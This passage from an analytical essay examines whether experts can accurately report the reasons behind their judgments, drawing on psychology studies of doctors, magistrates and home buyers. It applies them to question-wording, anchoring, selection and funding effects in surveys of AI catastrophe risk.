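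Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have produced a correlation of 1, since 14 choices are too few to pin down seven weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated the highest achievable correlation by simulating parents who chose strictly according to the weights the real parents had stated, and got 0.77. The real parents' correlation was well below that, so the measurement can't explain all of their errors.

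To see whether the errors mattered, Cash and Oppenheimer worked out which school each parent would have picked under the stated weights and under the fitted ones. The two sets of weights led to different schools in 16% of the choices, which is a serious error rate for a decision that shapes a child's education. But they led to the same school in the other 84%, presumably because one school was often the best under either set.

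In a later experiment, about 800 people also saw an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, which supposedly came from a new ratings website. Across the experiment's four versions, the grade's average fitted weight was 12% to 17%, while people stated weights of 6% to 12%. In every version, they underestimated how much they had relied on somebody else's summary judgment. The statistical model tends to push very low weights up, which may account for part of the gap. The result is still relevant to AI risk, because many experts have seen other people's estimates before they give their own.

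### Why the results differ

The difference more likely comes from how the two teams measured self-insight than from how well people know what they want in a home compared with a school. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, also tested choices between homes and found correlations of about 0.5, with similar results for jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

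First, the teams calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and correlated her stated weights with her fitted weights across the nine attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated stated with fitted weights across people. Suppose everyone puts a lot of weight on graduation rate and very little on the share of students taking advanced courses, and everyone says so. Each person would then score highly on Morris's measure. But if the small differences between people's stated weights were unrelated to the small differences between their fitted weights, the correlation on Cash and Oppenheimer's measure would be zero. The decision scientists' guess of 0.44 was well below Morris's results, but it would have been fairly close for Cash and Oppenheimer's home buyers.

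The comparison within a person is more useful for learning which of Ruth's considerations mattered most to her. Explaining why she is more worried than a colleague requires the comparison between people, which tests whether an expert who claims to care more than others about regulation actually gives it more weight. Cash and Oppenheimer's lower figures are therefore more relevant to explaining disagreement.

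The number of choices also matters. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights and method accurately. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that such long tasks tire people and push them into simple rules they wouldn't normally use, which are presumably easier to report. Their argument fits the finding that half of Morris's home renters relied on a single attribute, but not the high correlations among the other half.

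With only 14 choices, though, the fitted weights are unreliable. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people do the home-buying task twice, a day or two apart. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.76 for the stated weights but only 0.47 for the fitted weights. The researchers attribute most of this instability to people choosing inconsistently and some to the measurement. Whatever the cause, a person's stated weights can hardly match her fitted weights closely when the fitted weights change this much between sessions.

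In the same experiment, weights fitted to people's choices in the first session predicted 84% of their choices in the second, and the weights they stated in the first session predicted 82%. Asking people was almost as good as modelling their behaviour for predicting their later choices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people know little about their own priorities.

In the comparison of homes, jobs, colleges and partners, Cash and Oppenheimer again simulated people with perfect self-knowledge, who scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people scored 0.48 to 0.51, and the difference was statistically clear only for homes. Other measures showed a wider gap. Stated and fitted weights led to different choices in 6% to 7% of cases for the simulated people and 14% to 17% for the real ones. The figure was about 67% for simulated people who chose at random, so real people were much closer to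 perfect self-knowledge than to none.

The teams also made different assumptions about how people choose. Cash and Oppenheimer's model gives some weight to every attribute, so it poorly describes people who rely on only one. In their three studies of the method, no participant had a fitted weight above about 70% for any attribute, so someone who correctly said that she had looked only at the mortgage would appear to be exaggerating. This probably explains a small part of the difference, since only about 8% of participants stated a weight above 70%.

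A similar problem may have affected older research much more. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone added up weighted attributes in the thorough way, but only 40% of their own participants did. Suppose a renter chooses whichever home is better on more attributes, and truthfully says she gave them all equal weight. A model based on the size of each difference may assign her uneven weights, depending on which homes she saw, and make her accurate report look wrong. According to *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, people also use different strategies in experiments where they choose between imaginary political candidates, and this affects researchers' conclusions about which attributes matter.

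Rakow (2014) stated the general objection in a comment on Newell and Shanks's review. In a self-insight study, a statistician and the person who made a judgment each try to recover how she made it. If they disagree, the statistician may be wrong, or the questions may have forced the person to describe her thinking in terms that don't fit it. So the low scores in the older studies are weaker evidence against self-insight than they appear. The people in those studies may still have been inaccurate, and finding out how accurate they were would require reanalyzing the original judgments.

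### Influences missing from the list

In the studies of homes, films and schools, researchers always showed people the attributes in a table and then asked about those same attributes. People usually have to form opinions without a table. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined a messier case. They had 1,396 people say how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's responses, such as being factual or creative. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 AI models. People stated these general priorities in advance, so they aren't quite stated weights, but comparing them with the ratings raises the same problems.

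Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities by analysing the text. For example, they used the density of numbers and capitalised words to estimate how factual and informative a response was. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reliably give higher ratings to responses with the matching text feature. The researchers then replaced these measures with other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each AI model was. This time, people tended to favour models that others considered strong on the qualities they themselves had prioritised. A researcher who had used only the text measures might have concluded that people didn't know what they valued.

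Length, which the questionnaire on priorities had left out, was the feature most strongly linked to the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, being one standard deviation longer went with a rating about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also tended to consider longer responses more factual and informative. Someone who says she preferred a response because it was informative may be describing her impression correctly without realising that the response's length helped to create it. Or the longer responses may really have been more informative. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because they didn't vary length at random.

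People's specific comments were a better guide than their general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, but participants' priorities among the seven general qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. AI experts often give general reasons, saying, for example, that alignment is hard or that companies are reckless. These reasons may be sincere and still reveal little about which facts or experiences gave the experts that impression.

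Even an expert with perfect self-insight in this sense could leave out something important, because fitted weights explain only why a person's judgments differ from one case to another. Suppose that lunch with colleagues had raised all eight of Ruth's scenario estimates by five percentage points. Her fitted weights for progress, control methods and regulation would be the same as without the lunch, so she could report all three perfectly and never mention that the lunch had raised her estimates.

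## Do experts know their own reasons better than other people do?

When psychologists have compared professionals' stated weights with weights fitted to their judgments, the match has usually been moderate at best, and there is little sign that experience improves it. An AI expert might be expected to know her own reasons better than the people choosing homes, films and schools, who had no special training in what they were doing, because she has thought about her subject for years and often has to defend her views. Researchers who study experts tend to assume that they have this kind of insight. Zacharakis and Meyer (1998) point out in *A lack of insight* that most studies of venture capitalists rely on their later accounts of how they decided, on the assumption that these are accurate.

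### Doctors and cholesterol

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues had 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, judge 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol. For each patient, the doctor saw 13 details on a computer and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, from 0% to 100%. The researchers generated the details at random so that they hardly correlated with one another. Straight afterwards, each doctor said which way each detail had pushed their decisions and how much it had counted, from 0 to 10.

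On average, the doctors said that about ten of the 13 details had influenced them, but the researchers could detect an effect for only about four. The table shows some of the details that doctors most often said made them more likely to prescribe.

| Detail | Doctors who said so (of 34) | Doctors with a detectable effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
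| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 27 | 16 |

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to weigh so many at once. Some of the gap may be statistical. By a rough calculation, the researchers could tell a fitted weight from chance only if it reached about 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that nothing else counted. A doctor who reported a small influence could therefore have been right even if the researchers missed it. But the doctors also misjudged the relative sizes of the influences. They gave diabetes and family history the same median rating, 7 out of 10, although the average fitted weight was 0.15 for diabetes and 0.06 for family history.

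The doctors were more reliable when they said that a detail had made no difference than when they said that it had mattered. The details they dismissed usually had fitted weights close to zero, but a detail they called important might have had a large effect or none.

A later experiment suggests why. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes 30 family doctors who chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of what had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. Perhaps a doctor remembers checking the patient's blood pressure and concludes that it counted, although she would have prescribed the drug whatever the reading was. Similarly, an AI researcher who has spent months reading about whether AI systems might deceive their developers may sincerely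 give deception as a reason for her risk estimate, even if the reading didn't change it.

Other studies have also found that people name too many considerations. In 1996, Sensibaugh and Allgeier published a study of nine Ohio judges who read 48 imaginary cases and decided whether the pregnant teenager in each was mature enough to choose an abortion without her parents' consent. According to Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), the judges said they had used all six facts about each girl and weighted them equally. The weights fitted to their decisions showed a clear effect for only two to four of those facts.

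### Magistrates and bail

Dhami's own research was on English magistrates, most of whom are part-time volunteers rather than lawyers. They decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing at home or in custody. Dhami gave 81 of them imaginary cases described by nine facts, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's age and what the prosecution had asked for. The magistrates could grant bail, with or without conditions, or keep the defendant in custody. They also ranked the nine facts by importance.

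Dhami compared three models of how each magistrate decided. Two added up all nine facts. The third, called the Matching Heuristic, checks one fact at a time. It might start with the offence and predict a strict decision if the offence is serious. Otherwise it checks the next fact, or predicts unconditional bail if it has reached its limit on the number of facts. This model did best overall, and for 61 of the 81 magistrates the best version checked only one fact.

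Only 13 of those 61 magistrates had ranked that fact as the most important. About seven would have done so if they had ranked the facts at random. Across all nine facts, the average correlation between a magistrate's ranking and the model's was 0.09, close to zero. This low correlation is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because a magistrate who decides by one fact has no true order for the other eight.

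The model is also an unreliable standard. Dhami fitted it to 27 decisions per magistrate, whereas Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to fit nine attributes accurately. It predicted 66% of decisions correctly on seven further cases, when guessing would have got about half right. So some magistrates who disagreed with the model may have described themselves correctly. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tested the same kind of model on 639 traffic court files and didn't find it better than models that weigh several facts together.

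The magistrates also had a motive to give certain answers. They ranked the facts named in the bail law higher than the model did, and ranked facts such as the defendant's gender and the police's earlier decision lower. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to object to the inclusion of race. Dhami treats the rankings as what magistrates are willing to say in public, and doesn't assume they measure self-insight. So although the doctors' denials were fairly trustworthy, a magistrate's denial that gender mattered may not be.

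*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami's later article, reports that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a more complex model of how the law expects courts to decide. The rule relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had already decided, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A magistrate in one of these courts who cited the seriousness of the offence would be giving a proper justification, but may have been following somebody else's decision.

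### Does experience help?

Dhami found no clear relationship between magistrates' years on the bench and how well their rankings matched the model's (correlation 0.10). Legally qualified, paid magistrates had an average match of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for volunteers, but only nine magistrates were in the paid group. Since the model's rankings were unreliable, Dhami could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

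Accountants may be an exception. In 1980, Ashton and Kramer compared professional accountants with students and found signs that the accountants had more self-insight. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people report their reasons better when their profession teaches them explicit rules. Most of the Plymouth doctors, by contrast, said they had no protocol for treating high cholesterol or didn't follow the one they had.

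This is weak evidence for a general claim about experts. Several of the studies are very small, and some were mainly meant to demonstrate a method. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman told readers to treat their experiment as an illustration because its participants and cases were limited. In a 1988 review that Dhami quotes, Brehmer and Brehmer judged that no general conclusion about self-insight was possible.

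### Problems with the fitted weights

Fitted weights are hardest to interpret when the considerations tend to occur together. In the eight scenarios that Ruth judged, fast progress added six percentage points to her estimate and weak regulation added one. Suppose the organisers had thought it unrealistic to pair fast progress with strict regulation, so that fast progress always came with weak regulation. Her estimate would have risen by seven points each time, and nobody could have told from her answers how much each consideration contributed. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by combining details at random, but some of the resulting combinations may be ones a doctor would rarely see. Field's survey showed that AI experts' beliefs also come in clusters, so the experts may find it hard to imagine one consideration changing without the others.

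A single weight can also be the wrong way to describe how somebody thinks. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from a standard financial report. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the effect of one depended on the values of others. An AI expert may similarly think that fast progress is very dangerous if control methods are poor but hardly matters if they are good. If she has to score the importance of progress out of ten, any answer will be misleading.

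Different weights can also produce similar predictions. Dhami describes a 1974 study in which Dawes and Corrigan compared ways to weight the information in four prediction tasks. On new cases, equal weights predicted better than the statistically best weights in two of the four tasks. So a model that predicts an expert's judgments well may still have weights quite different from the expert's own.

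Stated weights have done better in some other tests. In 1975, Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking people for their weights, including having them divide 100 points among the considerations. According to Dhami, all seven sets of stated weights came fairly close to the fitted weights in predicting people's judgments. They came closer when people had three considerations to weigh than when they had seven. An expert whose estimate depends on two or three big questions may therefore describe it better than one who is weighing a dozen.

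People may also recognise their weights more easily than they can describe them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick out their own weights from among other people's. According to Dhami, they were quite successful and seemed to have more self-insight than when they had to produce the weights themselves. But some people may have needed only one clue, as a doctor who refuses to treat smokers could look for the set of weights that counts heavily against smoking.

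The recognition test was less encouraging for family doctors. In the other experiment in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out descriptions of their own prescribing from descriptions of their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights the researchers had fitted. If they had held firm beliefs about how they prescribed, they should have found their own statements easier to identify.

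### From patients to AI catastrophe

None of these studies compared stated and fitted weights for AI risk estimates. How well their findings apply to AI experts depends on how similar the tasks are, and the tasks differ in several ways.

| | Plymouth doctors | AI expert estimating catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 130 patients | One future, or a few scenarios |
| Considerations | 13, listed on a screen | Any number, often in her own words |
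| Delay before explaining | None | Minutes to years |
| Feedback | None during the task | None on catastrophe, some on nearer events |
| Familiar arguments | Medical knowledge of risk factors | Years of public debate |

Researchers can't fit weights to a single estimate. LEAP members answer dozens of questions a year, but the questions cover different subjects and don't share a list of considerations, so researchers can't use the answers the way they can use a doctor's decisions about the 130 patients. A doctor could also have looked for patterns in his own 130 decisions, as Morris's observers did with other people's choices, but Ruth has only one estimate, 8%, to look back on.

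Experts may make a different kind of mistake when they aren't given a list. The doctors overstated their influences when a researcher asked about 13 details in turn. AI experts who rate a long list of considerations may well do the same, but in a short written rationale they are more likely to leave influences out. Omitting a consideration from a rationale is also weaker evidence that it had no influence than a doctor's rating of zero, because the doctor had at least thought about the detail.

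Experts' accounts of their reasons should be less accurate for views they formed long ago, given how much Russo's students forgot within a minute. But when a panel asks its members how well AI will do on a new test by 2030, most probably work out an answer on the spot, and should remember more of how they reached it. The reasons they give for that number may be more accurate than the reasons they give for a probability of catastrophe they have been quoting since 2019.

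Feedback can teach people to judge well without teaching them how they judge. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition depends on a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and seldom carries over to other fields. By these standards, skill at building AI systems is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. But even a forecaster with an excellent record could be wrong about how she makes her forecasts.

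People seem to learn poorly how much weight to give each clue when they see only the outcomes. In a 1965 experiment that Dhami describes, Todd and Hammond gave people 200 practice judgments in blocks of 25. After each block, some participants saw how heavily they had relied on each clue and how well it predicted the outcome. They learned to judge much better than participants who saw only the right answers. AI experts get no such information about how they weigh clues, and when they estimate the risk of catastrophe, they don't get the right answers either.

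Familiarity with the public arguments could make an expert's account of her own reasons more or less accurate. In their rankings, the magistrates favoured the reasons that the law recognises, and an AI expert also knows which reasons her colleagues will respect. If she has explained in twenty interviews that companies are racing each other, she may give that reason automatically, whatever first led her to her estimate. But defending an argument in public can make her estimate depend on it. If critics persuade her that the race is over, she may feel obliged to lower her estimate, even if the race had nothing to do with how she first arrived at it.

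AI experts might know their own reasons better than the doctors did. The doctors worked through 130 patients in one sitting and probably spent only a few seconds on many of them. An AI expert who has reasoned at length, in words, has more to remember. But this helps only with the part of the estimate that came from deliberate reasoning, and experts may not know how large that part is.

An expert can avoid much of the problem by calculating the estimate. Suppose Ruth had ignored the lunch and multiplied three numbers: an 80% chance that somebody builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2100, a 20% chance that people then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that such a failure kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The result would be 8%. Readers could see how the estimate depends on each number without relying on her memory, and they could replace any number they disagreed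 with. Halving the 20%, for example, would give 4%.

But the record would cover only the calculation, not why she put the chance of losing control at 20%. She might have absorbed that number from colleagues. She might also have started with a feeling that 8% was about right and adjusted the inputs until they produced it. Dated drafts could reveal some of this by showing which numbers she changed and what the total was each time. An estimate that grew out of ten years of reading and conversation has no drafts, so apart from any notes she made at the time, her own account may be the only evidence.

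## What moves AI risk estimates without being named as a reason?

Researchers can detect some influences on AI risk estimates without asking anyone for reasons, by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and comparing their answers. Respondents can't name the wording as a reason because they see only one version.

### Different wordings of one question

AI Impacts has built several of these comparisons into its surveys of machine learning researchers. The cleanest, from 2023, compared two ways of asking when machines will be able to do every task. Respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Someone who expects a 50% chance by 2040 should give more than 50% for 2043 in either format, but the second group's answers implied less than 50% for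 that year.

Grace and colleagues also got later dates when they asked about fixed years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect isn't a fluke. They don't know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight in their published dates. Perhaps respondents take the fixed years as a hint about how far ahead it is sensible to look. A respondent asked to explain her date would probably talk about robotics or the speed of recent progress rather than the question format, and she could be quite sincere.

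The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is much bigger but harder to interpret, because the questions had different introductions. In all three surveys, the even-odds date for automating every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for every task. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or had in mind the year when employers would actually use the machines.

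If so, the two groups were partly answering different questions, and a later date for occupations could be reasonable. But the list of jobs may also have had its own effect. An expert who answered 2116 might explain that surgery is very hard to automate. That belief could really have influenced her answer, but she might not realise that she was thinking about surgery because the questionnaire had just included it.

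AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarizing the answers to both wordings as a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is more honest than quoting only one date, but it doesn't explain why the two wordings produce different dates.

The surveys also varied the question about extinction. Each respondent in 2023 got one of three versions, assigned at random.

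| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the people who got the second version gave higher answers. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce such a large gap between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may have made it easier to picture.

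The medians overstate this effect because people favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which is less than one might expect. Either AI researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

All respondents also divided 100% among five long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%. That is odd because this category is at least as broad as the outcome in the other questions, and respondents were supposed to assume that the machines would exist. Having to split 100% may have discouraged very high answers, although the median was again 5%.

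These answers date from October 2023, so they are better evidence of how question wording affects answers than of what AI researchers believe now. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Percentages and odds

The way the question was asked had a far larger effect in a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post, the median answer was 5% (1 in 20) when people answered with a percentage. When they saw the odds of some unlikely events and then filled in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues, citing the same research, describe a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude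 in estimates of existential risk from AI.

The second group gave odds instead of percentages, and it also saw examples first. One example was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so anyone who thought extinction was less likely than that had to write a number above 300,000. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and the smallest one above zero is already 1 in 100. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one that gave percentages after seeing the examples and one that gave odds without them.

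The graduates weren't experts, and AI researchers are more used to working with probabilities. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant something far smaller when they wrote 5%. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt she had to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to write a tiny number.

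This is a good reply to the idea that experts have a tiny number in mind and write it down wrongly. It is less convincing if they have no definite number in mind until asked, because the format could then help create their estimate. AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates (a median of 9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%). If longer reflection led people to tiny numbers, the first group's estimates should be lower. But people who are worried about AI probably think about it more, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.

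AI Impacts knew of only one study that had found the effect, and it may be much smaller for experts. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' answers by a factor of 100, their 5% would become 0.05%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

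### Estimates seen beforehand

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A commentator on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suspected that anchoring had affected the experts. The organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median among experts on existential risk in general was 4.75%.

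This is only a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The superforecasters had the same material, but their median was 0.38%. The commentator suggested that they were better at resisting the anchor, which is possible, but nobody measured whether they were. AI Impacts' respondents also gave a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, six years before the tournament, and their question didn't come with a list of earlier estimates. Perhaps many people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

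One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought the material had lowered some people's estimates. It mentioned two well-known estimates of around 10%, and the participant suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest respectable estimate. Seeing the same figures might therefore raise a sceptic's estimate and lower a worried person's, and the median could hide both effects.

Organisers could test the idea by giving forecasters identical material except for the earlier estimates. One group might see figures near 0.1%, another figures near 20%, and a third none. If the forecasts followed the figures, the figures would be influencing them, but not necessarily biasing them, because it can be sensible to learn from other people's estimates. A fourth group could see a number from an obviously irrelevant source, and any movement towards that number would be hard to defend.

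Answer options can act as anchors too. In the 2025 LEAP survey, experts compared the future with three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. A commenter on titotal's *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* objected that even the slow scenario assumed very rapid progress. Experts who expected much less had no option that fitted their view, and reading the scenarios may have changed their idea of what "slow" means. That effect is plausible but untested, since the commenter had no group of experts who saw different scenarios.

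### Unfamiliarity with safety research

An expert might also have a low estimate because she has never come across the arguments for a higher one. She could hardly give that as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially bad at noticing when something that didn't happen had influenced them, and never having read an argument is an example.

Field looked for this in the survey of 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. At most about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that also funded the study. Field asked how well the experts knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as protecting themselves. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew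 only the name.

Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Another comparison looks more striking. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

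Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But these correlations, like the clusters of beliefs in the same survey, can't show which came first. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find their first article on AI safety silly are unlikely to read a second. The safety researchers alone may also account for part of the correlation, since they knew the terms and were far more concerned than everyone else.

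A sceptic could use the same survey to make the opposite argument, that people worry because they don't know how AI systems work. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. This is only a correlation, and the claim about unfamiliarity with safety research calls for the same caution.

Field randomly assigned experts a passage to read, which is a better test of whether exposure to arguments changes opinions. Experts were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The news story, which didn't mention existential risk, had much the same effect as the warnings. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.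 Spending a few minutes on one passage may also change opinions far less than years of reading would.

### Who answers the survey

A survey's median can also be misleading because of who chose to take part. This selection affects the median without changing any individual's estimate, so it isn't a driver under the counterfactual test, and no respondent's rationale would reveal it.

AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023. It described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people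 in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences probably didn't inflate the risk estimates much. The median for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, so adding more people from industry might not have changed it. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so a sample with more people who had studied in Asia might have been more worried. People who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that the sample wasn't full of activists. The opinions of the 85% who didn't respond are still unknown, and these people may differ from the respondents in ways that public records don't show.

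People with strong opinions may decline surveys for opposite reasons. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined its survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to such research, raising worries that it would help people who want to slow down AI and that it would draw attention away from present-day problems.

Selection looks like a bigger problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Many people in that movement see AI as one of the world's most important dangers, so the gap between the two groups' estimates may partly reflect their social circles, not only their knowledge of AI. Superforecasters have their own culture too. One participant recalled that many of them saw recent AI progress as the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before.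 A habit of doubting dramatic predictions could have helped them on short-range political questions but misled them about AI.

An expert is unlikely to write that her estimate comes from the people around her. But group membership alone doesn't show that it does, because people join groups whose views they already share, and they also hear good arguments there. The difference between researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied elsewhere is similarly hard to explain. Those who studied in Asia also expected machines that can do every task to arrive 11 years sooner, and nobody knows whether this comes from their education, their colleagues, the news they read or something else.

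### Money and careers

Critics of AI risk surveys often cite their funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected that the AI Impacts results were skewed towards alarm, partly because of the framing of the questions and partly because organisations that promote effective altruism had helped fund the group. One of these organisations, Open Philanthropy, also funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys, together with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

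AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also spends much of the money on $50 payments to respondents, which should attract people with no special interest in AI risk. These are fair points, but they don't rule out subtler influences, such as a worried researcher's choice of questions. The complaint about framing is stronger than the one about funding because anyone can check it by trying another wording. Funding is a reason to check for bias, but it isn't evidence that any of the answers would have differed under another funder.

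A safety researcher's job depends on other people believing that AI is dangerous, while an engineer at an AI company may lose money or status if governments restrict AI. Either could give a sincere rationale without noticing that its conclusion suits them. It would be unfair to question experts' motives only when their estimates seem too high, or only when they seem too low.

There isn't much evidence that these interests matter in either direction. If working for a company made researchers play down the danger, those in industry should give lower estimates than academics, but the two groups had the same median in the AI Impacts survey. Field asked respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks are overstated. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The difference between industry and academia is small, and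 Field's sample included fewer than twenty people from industry. Safety researchers differed much more from both groups, but someone who thinks the risks are overstated is unlikely to become a safety researcher, so this doesn't show that the job made anyone more worried.

Following the same people as they change jobs would give better evidence. Even then, a researcher might leave a company because she had become worried, which would make it look as though leaving had raised her estimate. Those running the study would need several estimates from before the move to tell which came first.

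### From the group to the individual

Randomised wording avoids these problems because respondents don't choose which version they get. When the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording affected at least some respondents, whatever reasons they would have given. Researchers can also use the difference to calculate the minimum share of people affected. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the general extinction question, compared with 51% on the version about losing control. If those percentages hold for AI researchers as a whole, at least 4% of them would answer below 10% on one version and at or above 10% on the other.

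The true number of people affected by the wording could be much higher. If the wording about control moved ten people in a hundred above the line and six below it, the difference would still be four. Someone who moved from 2% to 6% wouldn't be counted. The calculation also doesn't identify who was affected. If Ruth had been in that survey, she might have answered 8% to either version.

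## What do written rationales for AI forecasts reveal?

Randomly varying a question shows what moves a group of experts, but to learn what any one of them was thinking about, researchers mostly have to rely on what experts write. LEAP collects written rationales from a panel of 339 experts (119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Over the first three surveys, or waves, the whole panel wrote 1.7 million words of rationales, according to Murphy and colleagues. The experts wrote more than 460,000 of those words, in about 5,000 rationales averaging 92 words each.

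Because the same people take part repeatedly, researchers can compare what a person writes in different years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that members in the eighth wave returned to a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Comparing high and low forecasters

For each question, Murphy and colleagues publish a summary that compares the rationales for high forecasts with those for low ones. It lists the main points on which the two groups of forecasters differed and quotes some of the rationales.

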